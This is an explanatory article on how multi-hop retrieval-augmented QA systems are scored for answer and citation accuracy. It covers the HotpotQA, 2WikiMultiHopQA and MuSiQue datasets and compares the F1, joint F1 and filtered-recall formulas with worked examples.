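# Citation accuracy in multi-hop retrieval-augmented answers: how correct answers and correct sources come apart

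## Multi-hop questions, retrieved passages and citations

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component called the retriever fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to write its answer to a question. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which presented the method as a combination of parametric memory, meaning what a model knows from its training, and a searchable store of text outside the model. Engineers can replace the outside store when facts change without retraining the model, and people can inspect the text that the model received. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in their review *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call it the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its training did not cover, such as a client's files or yesterday's news.

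A model that answers from retrieved passages can also cite them. In the simplest method, each passage has a number or title, which the model adds to its answer as it writes. Some systems instead select the evidence before writing the answer or search for it afterwards. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) focuses on the simplest method because the others, when carried out by a language model, require several calls and take longer.

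Many questions can be answered from one passage, but answering a multi-hop question requires finding several facts and linking each to the next. Each fact is a hop. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*, give a two-hop example: "Who is the maternal grandfather of Floris de Voogd?" The first hop uses a passage about Floris, a thirteenth-century Dutch nobleman, to identify his parents as Floris IV, Count of Holland, and Matilda of Brabant. The second uses a passage about Matilda to identify her father, Henry I, Duke of Brabant, who is the answer. Matilda is the bridge entity, the person, place or thing that links one hop to the next but is not named in the question.

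The answer, "Henry I, Duke of Brabant", appears word for word in the passage about Matilda. But that passage, as Huang and colleagues quote it, doesn't mention Floris de Voogd, so a reader who had only that passage could establish that Henry was Matilda's father but not that he was Floris's maternal grandfather. The passage about Floris links him to Matilda but doesn't mention Henry. Both passages are needed to establish the answer, so a model that cites only the one about Matilda has cited only half of the evidence.

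Retrieval poses a related difficulty. A single search for "Floris de Voogd" will find his page easily enough but may well miss Matilda's, because her name is not in the question. In the agentic systems that Tang and colleagues review, the model decides as it runs whether to search, for what and how often, so it can retrieve Floris's page, find Matilda's name there and search again.

Researchers who study citation often skip the search step and give the model a fixed, shuffled set of passages. The set contains gold passages, which the dataset's annotation lists as needed to establish the answer, and distractor passages, which are on a similar topic but not needed. If the model fails to cite a gold passage, the retriever did not cause the omission, because the passage was in the set.

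### Three datasets and the evidence they mark

Three datasets built on Wikipedia recur in this research. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built the oldest, HotpotQA, from the hyperlinks in the opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles. They paired each paragraph with the opening paragraph of an article it linked to, and paid crowd workers to write a question that needed both paragraphs. The subject of the linked article usually served as what they call the bridge entity, such as Thom Yorke in their example of a question about the birth date of Radiohead's singer. They chose these subjects by hand, because countries and very technical topics had made poor bridges.

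Roughly a quarter of the effort to collect HotpotQA's questions went into comparisons between two similar things, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. These questions need two facts but have no bridge entity, so the reader can look the facts up in either order. When Yang and colleagues classified a sample of 100 questions by hand, 42% required the reader to identify a bridge entity first and then use it for the second hop. HotpotQA is therefore a weaker test of following a chain than the term "multi-hop" suggests.

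The crowd workers also marked the sentences that determined the answer. Yang and colleagues call these sentences supporting facts. Marking sentences is more specific than marking passages. For example, one question about a rock musician's former band has five supporting sentences across its two paragraphs.

Later researchers found that models could answer many HotpotQA questions without linking the facts, for example by using only one passage. This is called disconnected reasoning, and both later datasets were designed to prevent it.

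Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, used a program to generate questions from templates instead of having people write them. Their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, combines Wikipedia summaries with Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For a bridge question, the program picks two triples that share an entity. It checks that the first article mentions this bridge entity but not the answer, and that the second article contains the answer, then fills in a template. Some questions combine a bridge with a comparison, such as which of two films has the director who was born first. These have four gold passages, one for each film and one for each director.

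For a small share of questions, the program also applies one of 28 logical rules, which combine two relations into one. For example, "mother" followed by "father" becomes "maternal grandfather". *ConRAG* (2026), a paper on multi-hop inference that uses the dataset, notes that such wording gives no hint of the bridge. The rule and the accompanying template, "Who is the [relation] of [name]?", fit the Floris de Voogd question exactly. Huang and colleagues attribute that question to MuSiQue, the third dataset, but it may come from this one, which would not change the logic of the example.

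Ho and colleagues also mark supporting sentences, and they add the triples so that the annotation records the path from question to answer as well as the text. A program marked the sentences automatically, taking the first one that contained the right name as evidence, whether or not it expressed the right relation. For instance, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as the husband of Rakel Dink, but the matching Wikipedia sentence describes her only as an activist and head of the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues tried to filter out such cases, then checked 100 of the remaining training questions by hand and still found eight mismatches between article and triple. On such questions, a model could cite every gold passage and still not give the reader proof of its answer.

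*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) builds multi-hop questions from existing single-hop questions in five other datasets. It joins two questions whenever the answer to one is a named entity mentioned in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" has the answer Hifikepunye Pohamba, so the joined question asks who succeeded the first President of Namibia.

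The next step, filtering, sets the dataset apart. Trivedi and colleagues blanked out the linking name in the later question ("Who succeeded ___?") and gave the question to trained models along with the gold passage and nine distractors. If the models still did well, the link was unnecessary and the team discarded the pair. Only 26.5% of the later questions passed. The team also removed opening questions that the models could answer without any passages, to guard against parametric memory. This safeguard is probably weaker now, since the filtering models were small by present standards and current models have stored far more from training.

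The team chained the surviving pairs into questions of two, three and four hops, which crowd workers wrote out as natural questions. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" has three hops: he died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. The passage for the middle hop has to place Belfast in Northern Ireland, but it need not contain Giles's name or the currency. A model that looks for passages resembling the question or the answer could therefore easily miss it.

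MuSiQue labels each hop with one supporting paragraph, the sub-question it answers and the intermediate answer, so a researcher can tell which hop a model failed to cite. It does not mark individual sentences. Its distractors are hard to spot because Trivedi and colleagues drew them from the supporting paragraphs for other questions. The validation set has 1,252 two-hop questions, 760 with three hops and 405 with four, so an average over the whole set gives the most weight to two-hop questions.

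| Dataset | Questions | Passages supplied with each | Gold passages | Evidence marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 112,779 | 10 | 2 | Sentences |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 192,606 | 10 | 2 or 4 | Sentences and triples |
| MuSiQue (answerable questions) | 24,814 | 20 | 2 to 4 | Paragraphs, sub-questions and their answers |

The passage is the only unit that all three datasets share. Trivedi and colleagues compared them at the passage level, and Huang and colleagues also score citations at that level.

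### Wrong answers and incomplete citations

Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish two failures that earlier work on citation had treated as one. In a response failure, the answer is wrong, so no passages could support it. In a citation failure, the answer is correct, but the cited passages do not include all the evidence needed. A citation success is a correct answer whose cited passages include all the needed evidence.

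The model trained by Huang and colleagues answered "Henry I, Duke of Brabant" and cited the passages about Floris and Matilda, which is a success. If a model gives the same answer but cites only the passage about Matilda, or cites that passage together with a distractor about another count of Holland, that is a citation failure. If it answers "Floris IV, Count of Holland", who was the father, that is a response failure no matter what it cites.

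A model might cite exactly the two gold passages but still draw the wrong conclusion from them and answer "Floris IV". Buchmann and Gurevych have no separate name for this case, and their main measure, filtered recall, excludes it because it counts the share of gold passages cited only on questions the model answered correctly. That is a sensible choice for studying citation failure, but if cited passages were compared with gold passages on every question, this answer would get a perfect citation score. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out another way a wrong answer can have a correct citation, which is when the model accurately repeats a false document.

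Separating citation failures from answering failures changes the scores considerably. Buchmann and Gurevych found that Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, cited 62.5% of the gold passages on MuSiQue across all questions, and 76.1% across those it answered correctly. Some apparent citation failures are therefore answering failures, which a developer would fix differently.

A reader who wants to check the right answer about Floris may find only Matilda's passage attached. As Buchmann and Gurevych describe, this reader must either search for more sources or discard a good answer. A less careful reader may see Henry's name on the cited page and stop there, having checked that he was Matilda's father and taken the rest on trust. The wrong answer with both gold passages attached is in one respect better for the reader, because anyone who reads the two passages can see the mistake and work out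 the correct answer.

A passage can support an answer even if the model didn't use it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and played a causal part in producing it. A model with Henry's name already in its parametric memory could write the answer first and then attach Matilda's passage because it looks suitable. This is called post-rationalisation, and Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, observe that the resulting citation can be correct but unfaithful.

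Readers have good reason to check cited sources. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with linked sources. For the 11 commercial models, all current in spring 2026, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

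There, the researchers used a language model to compare each claim with each cited page separately, after calibrating it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. This procedure can fail multi-hop claims even when the cited pages together support them. For example, a report that named Henry I as Floris de Voogd's maternal grandfather, with correct links to Matilda's and Floris's pages, could fail against Matilda's page for not mentioning Floris and against Floris's page for not mentioning Henry. Scoring such an answer fairly requires checking it against the cited passages together, which the lists of gold passages in the three datasets make possible.

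## How answer F1 and citation F1 are calculated

Once a dataset lists the gold passages, scoring citations is a matter of counting, and researchers score answers by counting too. Both scores are usually F1 scores, which combine two fractions. Precision is the share of what the model gave that is right. Recall is the share of what it should have given that it did give. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

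The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two fractions. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 is 0.18. A model that omits nearly everything it should include therefore gets a low F1, even if everything it does include is correct.

### Counting words in the answer

The usual method for calculating answer F1 is in *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, HotpotQA's official scoring script. Most of it matches Naver's copy of the *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*. SQuAD is an earlier dataset in which each question is about a single paragraph. PyTerrier, a toolkit for retrieval experiments, reuses HotpotQA's version.

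The script first normalises the model's answer and the reference answer by putting both in lower case, deleting punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and removing extra spaces. "Henry I, Duke of Brabant" becomes "henry i duke of brabant", which is five words. The script then counts the words the two answers share, counting a repeated word only as many times as it appears in both. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the model's answer, and recall is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference. The script also reports exact match, which is 1 if the two normalised answers are identical and 0 otherwise.

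Suppose a model answers the question about Floris de Voogd's maternal grandfather with "Henry I of Brabant". All four words are in the reference, so precision is 1. The reference has five words, so recall is 0.80 and answer F1 is 0.89. Another model answers "Henry II, Duke of Brabant", who was Matilda's brother, not her father. Four of its five words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80.

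| Model's answer | Correct? | Precision | Recall | Answer F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry I, Duke of Brabant | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Henry I of Brabant | Yes | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Henry II, Duke of Brabant | No | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The maternal grandfather of Floris de Voogd is Henry I, Duke of Brabant | Yes | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Henry I | Yes | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0 |
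| Floris IV, Count of Holland | No | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference, regardless of how close the answer is to the truth. The answer naming the wrong duke scores higher than two of the correct answers, so no F1 cut-off would separate right from wrong answers in this table. The answer naming Floris's father scores 0.20 because it shares the word "of" with the reference. Exact match gives the wrong duke a score of 0, but it gives the same score to every correct answer that isn't worded like the reference.

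Normalisation can even give a wrong answer a perfect score. Yang and colleagues list "79.92 million" as one of the HotpotQA answers. The script deletes decimal points, so a model that answered "7.992 million", a tenth of the right figure, would get 1 for both exact match and F1.

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested how well these scores agree with human judgement. They collected eight models' answers to 161 questions from four datasets and labelled each of the 1,288 answers as correct or incorrect. The correlation with their labels was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, with an F1 of 0.5 as the cut-off for a correct answer. At that cut-off, "Henry II, Duke of Brabant" counts as correct. Other cut-offs raised the F1 correlation to 0.45 at most. When language models judged the answers instead, the best one reached a correlation of 0.85.

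The models in that experiment reasoned step by step and often worded their answers quite differently from the reference. On HotpotQA, for example, Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, scored 7.1% on exact match and averaged 26.1% on F1, while the best judge accepted 84.6% of its answers. F1 would probably match human judgments more closely for a system that gives short answers in the dataset's style.

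A model can also raise its F1 by learning that style. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, trained Qwen3-32B on 80,000 generated questions about legal contracts. Its answer F1 on questions about other contracts rose from 21.66% to 38.58%, but it gained only about 0.56% on HotpotQA. They concluded that the model had mostly adapted to the style of legal answers and not become much better at multi-hop reasoning in general.

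### Yes/no answers and blanks

HotpotQA's script adds a rule to the SQuAD method. If either normalised answer is "yes", "no" or "noanswer" and the two answers differ, precision, recall and F1 are all zero. This stops a model from earning half credit by answering "yes and no", but it also gives zero to a correct answer that includes an explanation. For example, one HotpotQA question asks whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, and the reference answer is "yes". A model that answered "Yes, both had three" would score zero, instead of the 0.40 it would get from word counting alone. Yes/no questions made up 6% of the sample that Yang and colleagues classified by answer type, so a model that adds explanations could lose several points on them.

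A model can't raise its average by skipping hard questions. A blank answer scores zero because it shares no words with the reference. If the model's output file omits a question, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py* prints a warning and adds nothing to the total but still divides by the full number of questions, so the omission also counts as zero. The script treats missing citations the same way. For an empty citation list, precision would be zero divided by zero, so the script sets it to zero.

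### Counting the cited passages

For citations, the script compares two sets: what the model cited and what the annotation lists as gold. Order and repetition make no difference. Precision is the share of cited passages that are gold, and recall is the share of gold passages that the model cited. The formula for F1 then simplifies to:

citation F1 = 2 × gold passages cited ÷ (all passages cited + all gold passages)

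The question about Floris has two gold passages. If a model cites only Matilda's passage, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its citation F1 is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. If it cites both gold passages and one distractor, precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and F1 is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80. If it cites Matilda's passage and one distractor, F1 is 0.50.

The 0.67 may look better than it is, because the reader still can't complete the proof. Citing only the passage about Floris, which doesn't contain the answer, also scores 0.67. Citation F1 weights every gold passage equally, so the score doesn't show which hop is missing. It also depends on the gold list being complete, which isn't always true.

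The script calculates F1 for each question and then averages the results, which can give a different score from calculating F1 from average precision and average recall. Suppose a model cites only one of two gold passages on one question, and both gold passages plus two distractors on another. Each question has an F1 of 0.67, so the average is 0.67. Average precision and average recall are both 0.75, so an F1 calculated from them would be 0.75. The order of averaging matters even more for joint scores.

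Scoring also requires a way to decide whether a cited title is a gold title. The model trained by Huang and colleagues separates titles with commas, but one of its cited titles, "Matilda of Brabant, Countess of Holland", contains a comma itself. Splitting that list of two titles at every comma would produce three, only one of them gold, and give a perfect set of citations an F1 of 0.40. *ProvenAI* (2026), a paper on tracing answers to their sources, allows for inexact titles. It divides the number of different words that two titles share by the number of different words in both together, and reports results at similarity thresholds of 1 and 0.34. At the 0.34 threshold, a distractor titled "Ada, Countess of Holland" would count as Matilda's passage, because the titles share three of their six different words, a similarity of 0.5.

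F1 uses precision to penalise a model that cites too much. Buchmann and Gurevych's main measure instead uses a cut-off: it is a form of recall that considers only the first *k* citations. With *k* set to two, a model that cited Floris, a distractor and Matilda in that order would score 0.5, and one that put the distractor last would score 1. Citation F1 would be 0.80 in both cases.

### Sentences and passages

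HotpotQA's original scoring counts individual sentences, and systems must cite each one by its paragraph's title and its number within that paragraph. Most of the recent work counts whole passages instead.

Scoring citations by sentence rather than by passage can change the score completely. One HotpotQA question asks which band the late singer of Mother Love Bone had belonged to earlier. Five sentences are marked as supporting the answer, two in one paragraph and three in another. Suppose a model cites three of them: one that names the band Malfunkshun, one that identifies its singer as Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone, and one that describes Wood's death. A reader could establish the answer from these, but sentence-level F1 is 0.75 because two marked sentences are missing. Passage-level F1 is 1. If the model instead cited one unmarked sentence from each paragraph, sentence-level F1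 would be 0 and passage-level F1 would still be 1.

Passage-level scoring is therefore more lenient, and the reader still has to find the relevant line. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports separate F1 scores for documents and for the snippets within them, which shows whether a model found the right document but the wrong part of it.

The unit also affects how well models cite. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models whole documents divided into numbered chunks of 1 to 32 sentences, and compared statements for which the models had cited similar amounts of text. Citation scores were lowest for chunks of one or two sentences and usually peaked at four or eight. Moving from single sentences to the best chunk size for each model raised the model's citation score by 18% to 59% but changed its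 answer accuracy by less than 5%.

Their score is also called citation F1, but it uses a language model instead of a gold list to judge whether the cited text supports each statement. For precision, a chunk counts as correct if any part of it is relevant, which favours long chunks. This can't fully explain the results, because they judged recall on all the cited text together, and recall was also usually highest below the largest chunk size. Chunk size changed the ranking of models. For statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-8B beat Llama-70B by 0.54 to 0.40 with two-sentence chunks but lost to it with four-sentence chunks. Citation scores from papers that use different units are not comparable.

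### How F1 scores an incomplete chain

Suppose a question has *n* gold passages, and a model cites *m* of them and nothing else. Precision is 1 and recall is *m/n*, so citation F1 is 2*m*/(*m* + *n*). A model that cites only the final passage, which contains the answer, gets 2/(*n* + 1), and one that cites exactly two gold passages gets 4/(*n* + 2).

| What the model cites | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
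|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final passage | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Two correct passages | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| All gold passages but one | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The scores in the first two rows fall as the chain grows, although the model's habit stays the same. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* found such a habit in models answering biomedical questions from five documents, which cited only the first two in 81.8% of cases. If all five documents are gold, citing only the first two gives a citation F1 of 0.57.

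The scores in the last row rise because one omission is a smaller share of a longer list. But omitting one passage leaves the proof incomplete whether the question has two hops or four. On a four-hop question, a model that cites only three gold passages scores 0.86, while one that cites all four along with two distractors scores 0.80, even though only the second gives the reader enough to establish the answer.

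Averaging citation F1 over a dataset makes incomplete evidence harder to notice. On MuSiQue's validation set, where just over half of the questions have two hops, a model that always cited two correct passages would average 0.88 without ever citing all the evidence for a three-hop or four-hop question. A model that cited only the final passage would average 0.57 without giving complete evidence for any question. The best model that Huang and colleagues trained scored 0.64 on this set.

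Average recall has the same weakness. If a model cites each gold passage with a probability of 0.9, its expected recall is 0.9 however long the chain is. But if the omissions are independent, the chance that it cites all n passages is 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.81 for two hops, 0.73 for three and 0.66 for four.

Real omissions may not be independent. With four hops and the same recall of 0.9, the share of complete sets can range from 0.6, if every omission falls on a different question, to 0.9, if the model cites everything on 90% of questions and nothing on the rest. GPT-5.2, the best of the 18 models that Buchmann and Gurevych tested, cited 87.0% of the gold passages on the MuSiQue questions it answered correctly. If it omitted passages independently at that rate, it would cite complete evidence for 76% of its two-hop answers and 57% of its four-hop answers.

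Retrieval researchers have measured this difference directly. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a test of long-term memory in conversational agents, one search found 87.1% of the required facts but found all the facts for only 67.6% of questions. *QueryFlow* (2026) compares search methods for multi-hop questions, and which method is better depends on the measure. On MuSiQue, a system called HippoRAG 2 found 64.4% of the gold documents in its top ten results, compared with 61.6% for the paper's own system. But HippoRAG 2 found the complete set for 31.1% of questions, compared with 37.8% for the paper's system. These figures are for retrieved documents, but the same arithmetic applies to citations.

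HotpotQA's script also scores citations by exact match, which gives credit only if an answer cites all the supporting sentences and no others. The model that Yang and colleagues built in 2018 had a sentence-level citation F1 of 66.6% but cited exactly the right set on only 22.2% of questions. Exact match is stricter than a test of completeness because an answer fails if it cites even one unnecessary sentence.

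*More Context, Same Budget* (2026), a study of retrieval, measures only completeness. It scores each question 1 if the retrieved text includes all the gold evidence and 0 otherwise. The paper acknowledges that this is coarse, because missing one item scores the same as missing them all. The measure also needs a limit on how much text counts. If it were applied to citations without a limit, a model that cited all 20 passages supplied with a two-hop MuSiQue question would score 1, although its citation F1 would be 0.18.

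## How joint scores combine answers and citations

A system can score well on answer F1 and badly on citation F1, or the reverse, so researchers often combine the two into one number, usually called joint F1, to rank systems. At least three calculations share that name, and their results on the same output can differ by more than 20 points.

### The formulas

Yang and colleagues introduced the oldest version with HotpotQA. For each question, they multiply the answer's precision by the citations' precision, and do the same for recall:

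joint precision = answer precision × citation precision

joint recall = answer recall × citation recall

The joint F1 for each question is the harmonic mean of these two products, and a system's score is the average over all questions. The formula works equally well whether the citations point to sentences or passages. A question scores zero if the answer shares no words with the reference or if the citations include nothing from the gold list.

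Suppose a model answers "Henry I, Duke of Brabant" to the question about Floris de Voogd and cites only Matilda's passage. The answer's precision and recall are both 1, so multiplying citation precision and recall by them leaves both unchanged. Joint precision is 1, joint recall is 0.5 and joint F1 is 0.67, the same as citation F1.

*Compiled Memory* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) uses a simpler formula, answer F1 multiplied by supporting-fact F1, which is HotpotQA's citation F1 for sentences. The reported figures suggest that the paper multiplies the two scores for each question and then averages the products. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 78.07% on answers and 60.01% on supporting facts. The product of those averages is 46.85%, but the reported joint F1 is 48.64%. An average of products is higher than the product of the averages when two scores tend to be high on the same questions,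 so GPT-4o's good answers and good citations occurred together slightly more often than they would have if unrelated.

This formula and HotpotQA's give the same result whenever the answer, or the list of citations, has equal precision and recall. Otherwise they differ a little:

| Answer | Passages cited | Answer F1 | Citation F1 | HotpotQA's joint F1 | Product of the two F1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
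| Henry I, Duke of Brabant | Matilda | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Henry I | Matilda | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Henry I | Floris, Matilda, one distractor | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

HotpotQA's formula gives the lower score in the second row, where the answer and the citation list are both too short, and the higher score in the third row, where the answer is too short but the citation list is too long. There is no obvious reason why an unnecessary citation should partly make up for missing words in an answer, but the effect is small.

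The harmonic joint score is a much bigger departure. It is the harmonic mean of a system's average answer F1 and average citation F1, so the averaging comes first. Huang and colleagues use joint F1 as their primary measure without giving a formula in their main text, but their results fit this calculation. Before training, their model had an answer F1 of 60.65 and a citation F1 of 36.47 on HotpotQA, and they report a joint F1 of 45.55:

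2 × 60.65 × 36.47 ÷ (60.65 + 36.47) = 45.55

The other two formulas could not have produced this number. Both multiply fractions that are at most 1, so the result for any question can't be higher than its answer F1 or its citation F1, and the average result can't be higher than the lower of the two averages, which here is 36.47. A harmonic mean always lies between its two inputs, so on the same output the harmonic joint score is never lower than per-question joint F1 and is usually well above it.

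### When good answers and good citations fall on different questions

For example, a model might answer the first of two questions correctly but cite only one of its two gold passages. On the second question, it might cite both gold passages but give a wrong answer that shares no words with the reference answer.

| | Answer F1 | Citation F1 | Per-question joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, one gold passage cited | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
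| Wrong answer, both gold passages cited | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Per-question joint F1 is 0.33, while the harmonic joint score, calculated from the answer average of 0.50 and the citation average of 0.83, is 0.63. The harmonic score is higher because the second question's perfect citations raise the citation average, even though its answer is wrong. A score of 0.33 is still generous, because neither question gives the reader a right answer with complete evidence.

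Suppose one system gives right answers with perfect citations on half of its questions and fails at both on the rest. A second system gives right answers with entirely wrong citations on half of its questions, and wrong answers with perfect citations on the other half. Both systems average 0.50 for answers and 0.50 for citations, so both have a harmonic joint score of 0.50. Per-question joint F1 is 0.50 for the first system but 0 for the second, which never gives a right answer that users could check from its citations.

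The harmonic joint score is calculated from the average answer score and the average citation score, which don't preserve which citations went with which answer. It therefore can't show whether the answer and citations for a given question were both correct. In particular, it doesn't measure the share of right answers with incomplete citations, which matters to someone checking an answer. The score adds no information beyond the two averages, although it falls as the difference between them grows if their sum stays the same.

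Average answer and citation scores don't determine how often a model gets both right on the same question. Huang and colleagues' best model, trained on 5,000 MuSiQue questions, had an answer F1 of 47.18, a citation F1 of 64.48 and a harmonic joint score of 54.49. If every answer and every citation list were either perfect or worthless, both would be perfect on between 11.66% and 47.18% of questions. The upper limit assumes that every right answer had perfect citations, and the lower limit is the amount by which the two scores add up to more than 100. Real scores include partial credit, so these limits are only illustrative, but the joint score of 54.49 is above even the upper one.

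### HotpotQA's baseline and later systems

The choice of formula makes a large difference for the model that Yang and colleagues published with HotpotQA in 2018. On the development set, its answer F1 was 58.28, its supporting-fact F1 was 66.66 and its official joint F1 was 40.86. The harmonic formula would have given 62.2. A later paper that reported 62.2 for the same output would appear to improve on the official baseline by 21 points.

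*Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025), a more recent paper, keeps the official formula and so allows a fairer comparison. It uses separate language models trained to select paragraphs, select sentences and write the answer. Its best system reached an answer F1 of 89.01 and a joint F1 of 79.70 on the same kind of task. The crowd workers whom Yang and colleagues tested on a sample of 1,000 questions had a joint F1 of 82.55.

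HotpotQA also has a joint exact match, which is 1 only if the answer matches the reference exactly and the cited sentences are exactly the gold ones. Dividing it by answer exact match gives the share of exactly right answers that came with exactly right support. For the 2018 baseline, this is 11.56 ÷ 44.44, or 26%. The other 74% were missing at least one supporting sentence or included at least one unnecessary one.

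A year later the share was much higher, at 66% (35.40 ÷ 53.70) for QFE, a system that replaced the baseline's method of choosing supporting sentences with one based on a summarisation model. Tu, Huang and colleagues (2019) list both scores in *Select, Answer and Explain*. QFE's own paper, *Answering while Summarizing* (2019), attributes part of the improvement in precision and exact match to adaptive termination, which lets the system determine when to stop extracting sentences.

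| System | Answer exact match | Support exact match | Joint exact match | Exactly right answers with exactly right support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA baseline (2018) | 44.44% | 21.95% | 11.56% | 26% |
| QFE (2019) | 53.70% | 58.80% | 35.40% | 66% |
| GPT-4o with a basic prompt | 64.67% | 28.03% | 19.67% | 30% |
| GPT-4o with an improved prompt | 65.90% | 32.50% | 23.33% | 35% |

Rhodes and Kang tested GPT-4o on samples of 500 questions, so its results are only roughly comparable with the others. GPT-4o answered more questions exactly than QFE did but matched the gold sentences far less often. The most likely reason is that QFE learned from tens of thousands of examples which sentences HotpotQA's crowd workers tend to mark, while GPT-4o had only written instructions. Exact match therefore partly measures how well a system imitates the annotators. Even the crowd workers in the human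 test had a joint exact match of only 52.3%, and Yang and colleagues note that the workers agreed less about supporting facts than about answers.

QFE's support was exactly right on 58.80% of questions, but its support and answer were both exactly right on only 35.40%. On the other 23.40%, the support was exactly right but the answer did not exactly match the reference. These make up about half of all the questions where QFE's answer was not an exact match, though some of those answers were probably correct but worded differently. The harmonic formula credits QFE for all of these citations, while per-question joint F1 credits them only to the extent that the answer shares words with the reference.

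The choice of formula can change which system ranks first. On HotpotQA's test set, Tu and colleagues report an official joint F1 of 59.82 for DFGN, another system from 2019, and 59.61 for QFE. The harmonic formula would put QFE ahead, 75.4 to 75.2. Both leads are too small to mean much, but leaderboards rank systems on margins like these.

### Gains and losses that a joint score hides

Rhodes and Kang chose a joint score as their main measure because they wanted to penalise a system that improved its answers while its citations got worse. Their method collects lessons from GPT-4o's successes and mistakes on training questions and adds them to its prompt. In the first version, the lessons covered only how to find the answer. According to the paper's text, answer F1 rose while supporting-fact F1 fell, which was the trade-off they feared.

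The paper's own results table contradicts this. The first version, with answer-only lessons, raised answer F1 by 1.28 points and supporting-fact F1 by 2.35. When Rhodes and Kang added lessons about which sentences to cite, the gains over the basic prompt were 1.21 and 3.17 points. The extra lessons improved the citations and left the answers about the same, but the published figures don't show that the answer-only lessons did any harm.

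A joint score may not reveal that a system's citations have become worse. If answer F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.70 while citation F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.62, their harmonic mean would rise from 0.65 to 0.66, and the product of the two averages would rise from 0.42 to 0.43. A developer who looked only at the joint score would conclude that the system had improved.

### Scoring citations only when the answer is right

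Joint exact match is the share of questions answered correctly multiplied by the share of those correct answers that have the right support. An increase in either share can raise the score, so a researcher studying citation failure needs the second share alone. That share is called a conditional measure because it counts only questions that meet a condition, in this case a correct answer. The 26% and 66% above are conditional measures.

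Filtered recall, which Buchmann and Gurevych introduced, is a less strict one. They calculate it as follows:

1. Keep only the questions on which the model's answer scores above 0.7. For MuSiQue, this score is answer F1.
2. For each of these questions, take the model's first *k* citations, where *k* is one more than the number of gold passages.
3. Find the share of the gold passages that appear among those citations, and average it over the questions kept.

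The question about Floris has two gold passages, so *k* is three, which allows for one unnecessary citation. If a model answers correctly and cites Floris, a distractor and Matilda in that order, its recall is 1. If it cites two distractors before Matilda, its recall is 0.5.

The cut-off treats the order of the citations as a ranking, although the prompt didn't ask the models to put the best ones first. Buchmann and Gurevych found some justification for this, since most models' later citations were less often correct than their earlier ones. The GPT models' citations, however, were highly precise in every position.

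The answer threshold has the same weaknesses as answer F1. The filter would keep the wrong answer "Henry II, Duke of Brabant" and remove the right answer "Henry I". Buchmann and Gurevych asked for short answers and gave three examples in the prompt, so fewer right answers should fail because of their wording. These measures don't help with wrong answers that resemble the reference.

Filtering also means each model's score comes from a different set of questions. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.2 answered 68.6% of the 2,417 questions correctly, or about 1,660. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of the Qwen models tested, answered 1.1% correctly, or about 27. A weak model may have answered only the easiest questions, and the evidence for those questions may also be easier to cite. To compare two models fairly, a researcher could score both on the questions both answered correctly.

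Filtered recall is an average, so it doesn't show what share of correct answers have complete evidence. GPT-5.2 scored high on MuSiQue, but its citations missed at least one gold passage on 504 of the questions it answered correctly, or about 30%.

### Whether the scores reflect what helps people

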